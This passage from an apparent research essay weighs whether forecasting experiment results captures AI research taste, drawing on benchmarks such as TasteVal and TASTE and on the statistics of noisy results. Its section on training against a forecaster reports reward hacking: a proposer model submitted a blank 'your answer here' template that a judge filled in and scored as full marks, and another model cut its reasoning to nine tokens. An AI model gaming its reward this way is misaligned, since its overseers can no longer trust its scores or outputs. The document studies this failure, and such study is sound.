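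A forecaster can only rank the ideas it receives. To find out how original models' own ideas are, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from TasteVal, 30 from each of 18 models. It used four classes:

- **Tuned:** a known recipe with new settings.
- **Composed:** published components in a new combination.
- **Modified:** at least one component with a changed structure.
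- **Invented:** at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

It found no inventions in these submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most compute-efficient tenth of attempts. More efficient attempts went further beyond known recipes. When an attempt's compute multiplier was below 0.5, most submissions only tuned a recipe, while above that level most combined components. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission in 30.

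The experts invented nothing either. Their submissions were all tuned (20%), composed (72%) or modified (8%). An expert can evidently do well on these tasks in 40 hours without inventing anything, so the result doesn't show that models are worse at invention than people. There were also only about two dozen expert attempts. If experts invented something in one attempt out of ten, 24 attempts would still include no inventions 8% of the time.

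Better forecasts alone may not make a model more inventive. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model to propose ideas and rewarded it based on how those ideas performed in real experiments. A perfect forecaster of the results would have given it much the same rewards. The average idea improved during training, but the best one did not, and the model converged on two ideas. This is a poor outcome for a laboratory that would gain more from one breakthrough than from many small, safe improvements.

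Training on forecasts improved the best proposals from Lin and colleagues' model, but a model may stop exploring even when its rewards are error-free.

### Choosing the problem

Forecasting tests and TasteVal both fix the problem in advance. *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, comes closer to testing the choice of problem. Models have to pick which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

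Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a laboratory's own tests miss. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

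Models matched these preferences on about 41% to 60% of pairs, where guessing gets 50%. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, was above chance, and only narrowly. Other researchers' scores matched an estimated 77% of the preferences. The models struggled partly because they favoured the proposal that best answered the original question, although they were told not to focus on this. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the question was absent, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison.

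The 77% measures agreement, and nobody carried out the projects to see which researcher was right. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. To see what these figures imply, suppose that researchers as a group have a real preference in each pair, and that each researcher identifies it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

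agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53% implies that one researcher's first opinion matches the group's preference 62% of the time, which is only a little better than a coin toss. On the filtered pairs, agreement of 77% implies a match 87% of the time, so even a model that always identified the group's preference would score only about 87%.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. About 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. A good forecaster could help settle these. Another 21% came from different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to weigh them. Knowing the results in advance would not settle all of those, since two people can agree on what a project will find and still disagree on whether it matters. Many of the rest came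 from misreading or unclear writing.

Citations offer another way to score the choice of problem. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to train one model to judge papers, then rewarded a second model for ideas that the first rated highly. The first model also worked on papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. But the second model's reported success is that its ideas were judged to have higher potential, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

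Citations also depend on how popular a topic is and how easily others can reuse a method, and a paper can collect hundreds of them because later papers use it as a weak baseline. Leading models of late 2025 were poor at ranking 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations, but even a good score would have been hard to interpret.

Preferences and citations measure agreement with a research community, and the community can be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, a model that perfectly imitated the experts' majority vote would have picked the better idea in fewer than half of the pairs.

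### Experiments that are worth running because they may fail

Researchers can learn the least from the experiment that is most likely to succeed. Suppose a new architecture would take 40,000 processor-hours to develop and would save a laboratory 100,000 if it is sound. The researchers think there is a 30% chance it is sound. Developing it straight away would use an average of 10,000 more processor-hours than it saved (40,000 − 0.3 × 100,000), so without more evidence they should drop it. They have time for one experiment before they decide.

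| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the architecture is sound | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of success if it is not | 90% | 10% |
| Overall chance of success | 91.5% | 31% |
| Chance that it is sound after a success | 31% | 77% |
| Chance that it is sound after a failure | 18% | 9% |
| Value of the test in processor-hours | 0 | 11,600 |

Developing the architecture is worthwhile only if the chance that it is sound exceeds 40%. The easy test will probably succeed, but the researchers would drop the architecture whatever the result, so the test is worthless to them. The hard test has only a 31% chance of succeeding, but if it does, they should go ahead, with an expected gain of about 37,400 processor-hours. The hard test is therefore worth running if it uses less than about 11,600 processor-hours.

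A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give the easy test a 91.5% chance and the hard test 31%, and a laboratory that ranked experiments by these numbers would choose the easy test, which is worthless. The first two rows of the table matter more, because they show how much the result depends on whether the architecture is sound. A skilled forecaster could supply those numbers too, and the laboratory would only have to add the costs and benefits. But forecasters are usually tested only on the overall result, so two of them could get the same score and disagree completely on the first two rows.

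Foster and colleagues partly addressed this by changing what counts as a correct answer. In their test pairs, the better program was the one whose later modifications reached the higher score, so a program could count as better because it was easy to improve. They acknowledge that this label is biased, because the agent had spent more time on programs with strong early scores. Their rule also gives no credit to a failed experiment that saves a laboratory from a year of wasted work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* leaves open how to balance immediate gains against knowledge that would help with later decisions.

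### Interpreting the result

Forecasting accuracy does not measure how well a researcher decides whether to believe a result. The strongest experts in TasteVal used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. They later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

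A researcher who doesn't know how much results vary between repeated runs could easily mistake noise for a modest improvement and build on it. On the four tasks in TasteVal's forecasting test, the standard deviation between repeated runs is about a quarter of the usual change from one experiment to the next. An attempt by Fable 5.1 contains about 24 experiments. By a rough calculation, if none of 24 changes had any effect, the best result would still be 1.9 standard deviations above average, which is nearly half the usual change.

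Fable 5.1 still needed less compute than the experts on average, so the habit can't have done much harm on these tasks, where scoring is fast and accurate. It would probably do more harm on a project where scores are noisier or each run takes weeks.

Researchers at the frontier often have no agreed measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring function, the validation data and the validation scores on four of the tasks, and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see the metric, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts working under the same conditions.

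Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the real result poorly. Designing a good substitute for a missing metric is a large part of some research projects, and a forecasting question that names the metric doesn't test that skill.

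A good forecast that includes a range can help a researcher interpret a result. If she expects a loss between 3.05 and 3.15 and gets 2.60, she should look for a mistake, such as test data in the training set, before trusting the result. Without the forecast, she might have accepted it as a breakthrough. But pairwise accuracy and R² use only the central prediction, so a model can score well on both even if it can't estimate its own uncertainty.

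A model can also score well without explaining its predictions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, one model learned to skip its reasoning. Its answers shrank to nine tokens, and its rewards recovered to about their earlier level. An answer that short can name the better idea, but it gives a researcher no reasoning to learn from if the prediction is wrong.

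### Ideas without precedent

Forecasters learn from past results, but a breakthrough may not resemble any of those results. This worry rests on the view that taste comes mostly from doing experiments and goes out of date as research moves on. Reading can give a language model a large amount of taste, but only once, and further reasoning can't fully replace new results.

The evidence mostly fits this view. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* found that records of past experiments improved forecasts much more than extra reasoning did. Wen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same data raised GPT-4.1's score by about 25 points but GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 8.7 points, from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge ends in September 2021. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because it knew more about recent research, although it is also the stronger reasoner.

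Taste goes out of date more slowly if it carries over well to new conditions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* tested this transfer across five set-ups that train small language models. For each set-up in turn, Claude Opus 5 chose three of 16 experiments using records from only the other four set-ups. On average, the gain it lost by missing the best experiment was 52% smaller with these records than without them. The records helped in four set-ups and slightly hurt its choices in the fifth, Marin.

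A method that only looked up the most similar past experiments lost almost twice as much as Claude Opus 5 did without any records. The language model must therefore have learned something more general from the records than which changes had worked. But all five set-ups train ordinary language models with 100 to 190 million parameters, so the test doesn't show whether the lessons would carry over to a new kind of model or a much larger one.

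Wen and colleagues' system also did well on unpublished ideas, which is the usual reply to the worry about precedent. But that sample was too small to rule out guessing, and the ideas were not a new kind, since they were all ways to prompt a language model, a subject of thousands of earlier papers.

A more direct test would ask a model with a fixed training cut-off and newly trained models of similar ability to predict the results of each new quarter's experiments. The rate at which the old model fell behind the newer ones would measure how quickly its taste was going out of date.

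### Training against a forecaster

A test measures a forecaster's accuracy on ideas from other sources. When developers use the forecaster to reward a model for its own proposals, the model can learn to propose ideas that the forecaster overrates. This is how Lin and colleagues' forecaster became less accurate than guessing.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, with a judge in place of a forecaster. One model learned to propose research ideas, and a second model judged each proposal by comparing it with the abstract of a real paper. After about six passes through the training data, the first model began to submit a blank template, with a line such as "your answer here" where the idea should have been. The judge had been given the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks, and the average reward rose from near zero to near 1. The researchers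 found the problem by reading some of the answers that received full marks.

A forecaster doesn't see the right answer, so this trick would not work on it. But the forecaster might still assume a sensible implementation of a vague proposal and predict a gain that the actual code wouldn't produce.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, analyse the problem mathematically. In their set-up, an agent writes programs and learns from the scores that a language model predicts for them, where

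predicted score = true score + bias + noise

The bias is the part of the error that would remain if the model predicted the same program's score many times and averaged the predictions. The paper derives an upper bound on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible score. One term of this bound shrinks as training continues, and another depends on the noise. The third term, which more training doesn't reduce, grows with the square of the largest bias.

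This means training can't guarantee a good result, but a biased forecaster doesn't always do harm. If it overrates every program by the same amount, the agent learns just as well, because it learns from the differences between programs for the same task. The bias does harm when the forecaster overrates some kinds of program more than others.

To address this, Yang and colleagues actually ran about 10% of the groups of programs. They used the results to fit a curve that maps predicted scores to real ones, and gave real results more weight when the predictions were less reliable. Training was three to four times faster than with real runs alone, and the agents did at least as well.

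The curve can correct a forecaster that is too optimistic overall, but it can't reverse the order of two programs, because the program with the higher predicted score never gets a lower corrected score. If the forecaster overrates one kind of idea, those ideas stay ranked above their rivals after the correction, and only the real runs provide evidence against them. Lin and colleagues' remedy can change the order because it adds new results to the records the forecaster reads.

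These failures matter less when a laboratory uses forecasts only to choose from a list, because nothing has adapted the list to the forecaster's mistakes. Pairwise accuracy on a fixed test is a reasonable guide to that use, but a poor one to how the forecaster will perform after thousands of rounds of training against it.

### Why forecasting might still be the core skill

A sufficiently good forecaster could do much of the research work that these tests leave out. If a model could predict the result of any experiment, it could assess thousands of ideas without running the experiments and keep the best. It could work out what each experiment would show if a hypothesis were true and if it were false, which a researcher needs to know to choose an informative test. It could also recognise when a real result was unexpected. On this view, proposing, planning and interpreting experiments are mostly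 uses of the same ability to predict results.

Forecasting combined with search might even produce inventions. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 ideas and only the best one is a breakthrough. Without forecasts, a laboratory would have to test 5,000 of them to have a 50% chance of finding it. If forecasts and results follow a bell curve, and the laboratory tests the ideas with the best forecasts first, it would have to test only about 40 with a forecaster whose R² is 0.49, like that of Opus 5.5 on Kaggle tasks. With Kimi K3's R² of 0.13, it would have to test about 850.

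The lack of inventions in TasteVal doesn't contradict this. If one experiment in 10,000 were an invention, there would still be an 85% chance of finding none among 1,600. A model that seems unable to invent might just produce good new ideas too rarely for anyone to notice. A better forecaster would make those ideas much easier to find.

The bell curve is the weakest part of this argument because it is only valid if the forecaster is as accurate about the breakthrough as about ordinary ideas, and past results are least useful for predicting the breakthrough. If the forecaster rates the breakthrough as average, the laboratory will still have to run thousands of experiments to find it. A forecaster also can't help if the model never proposes the idea.

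Forecasts also don't determine which goals a laboratory should pursue. Even correct predictions of every experiment's result would not give the laboratory a reason to choose a safer system over a cheaper one.

Forecasting also has a practical limit, because an accurate forecaster needs experiments to learn from. The records in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* took about 172,000 hours on H100 processors, or 65 hours per experiment. A laboratory would have to keep running new experiments as its methods changed, especially in the areas where it had run the fewest.
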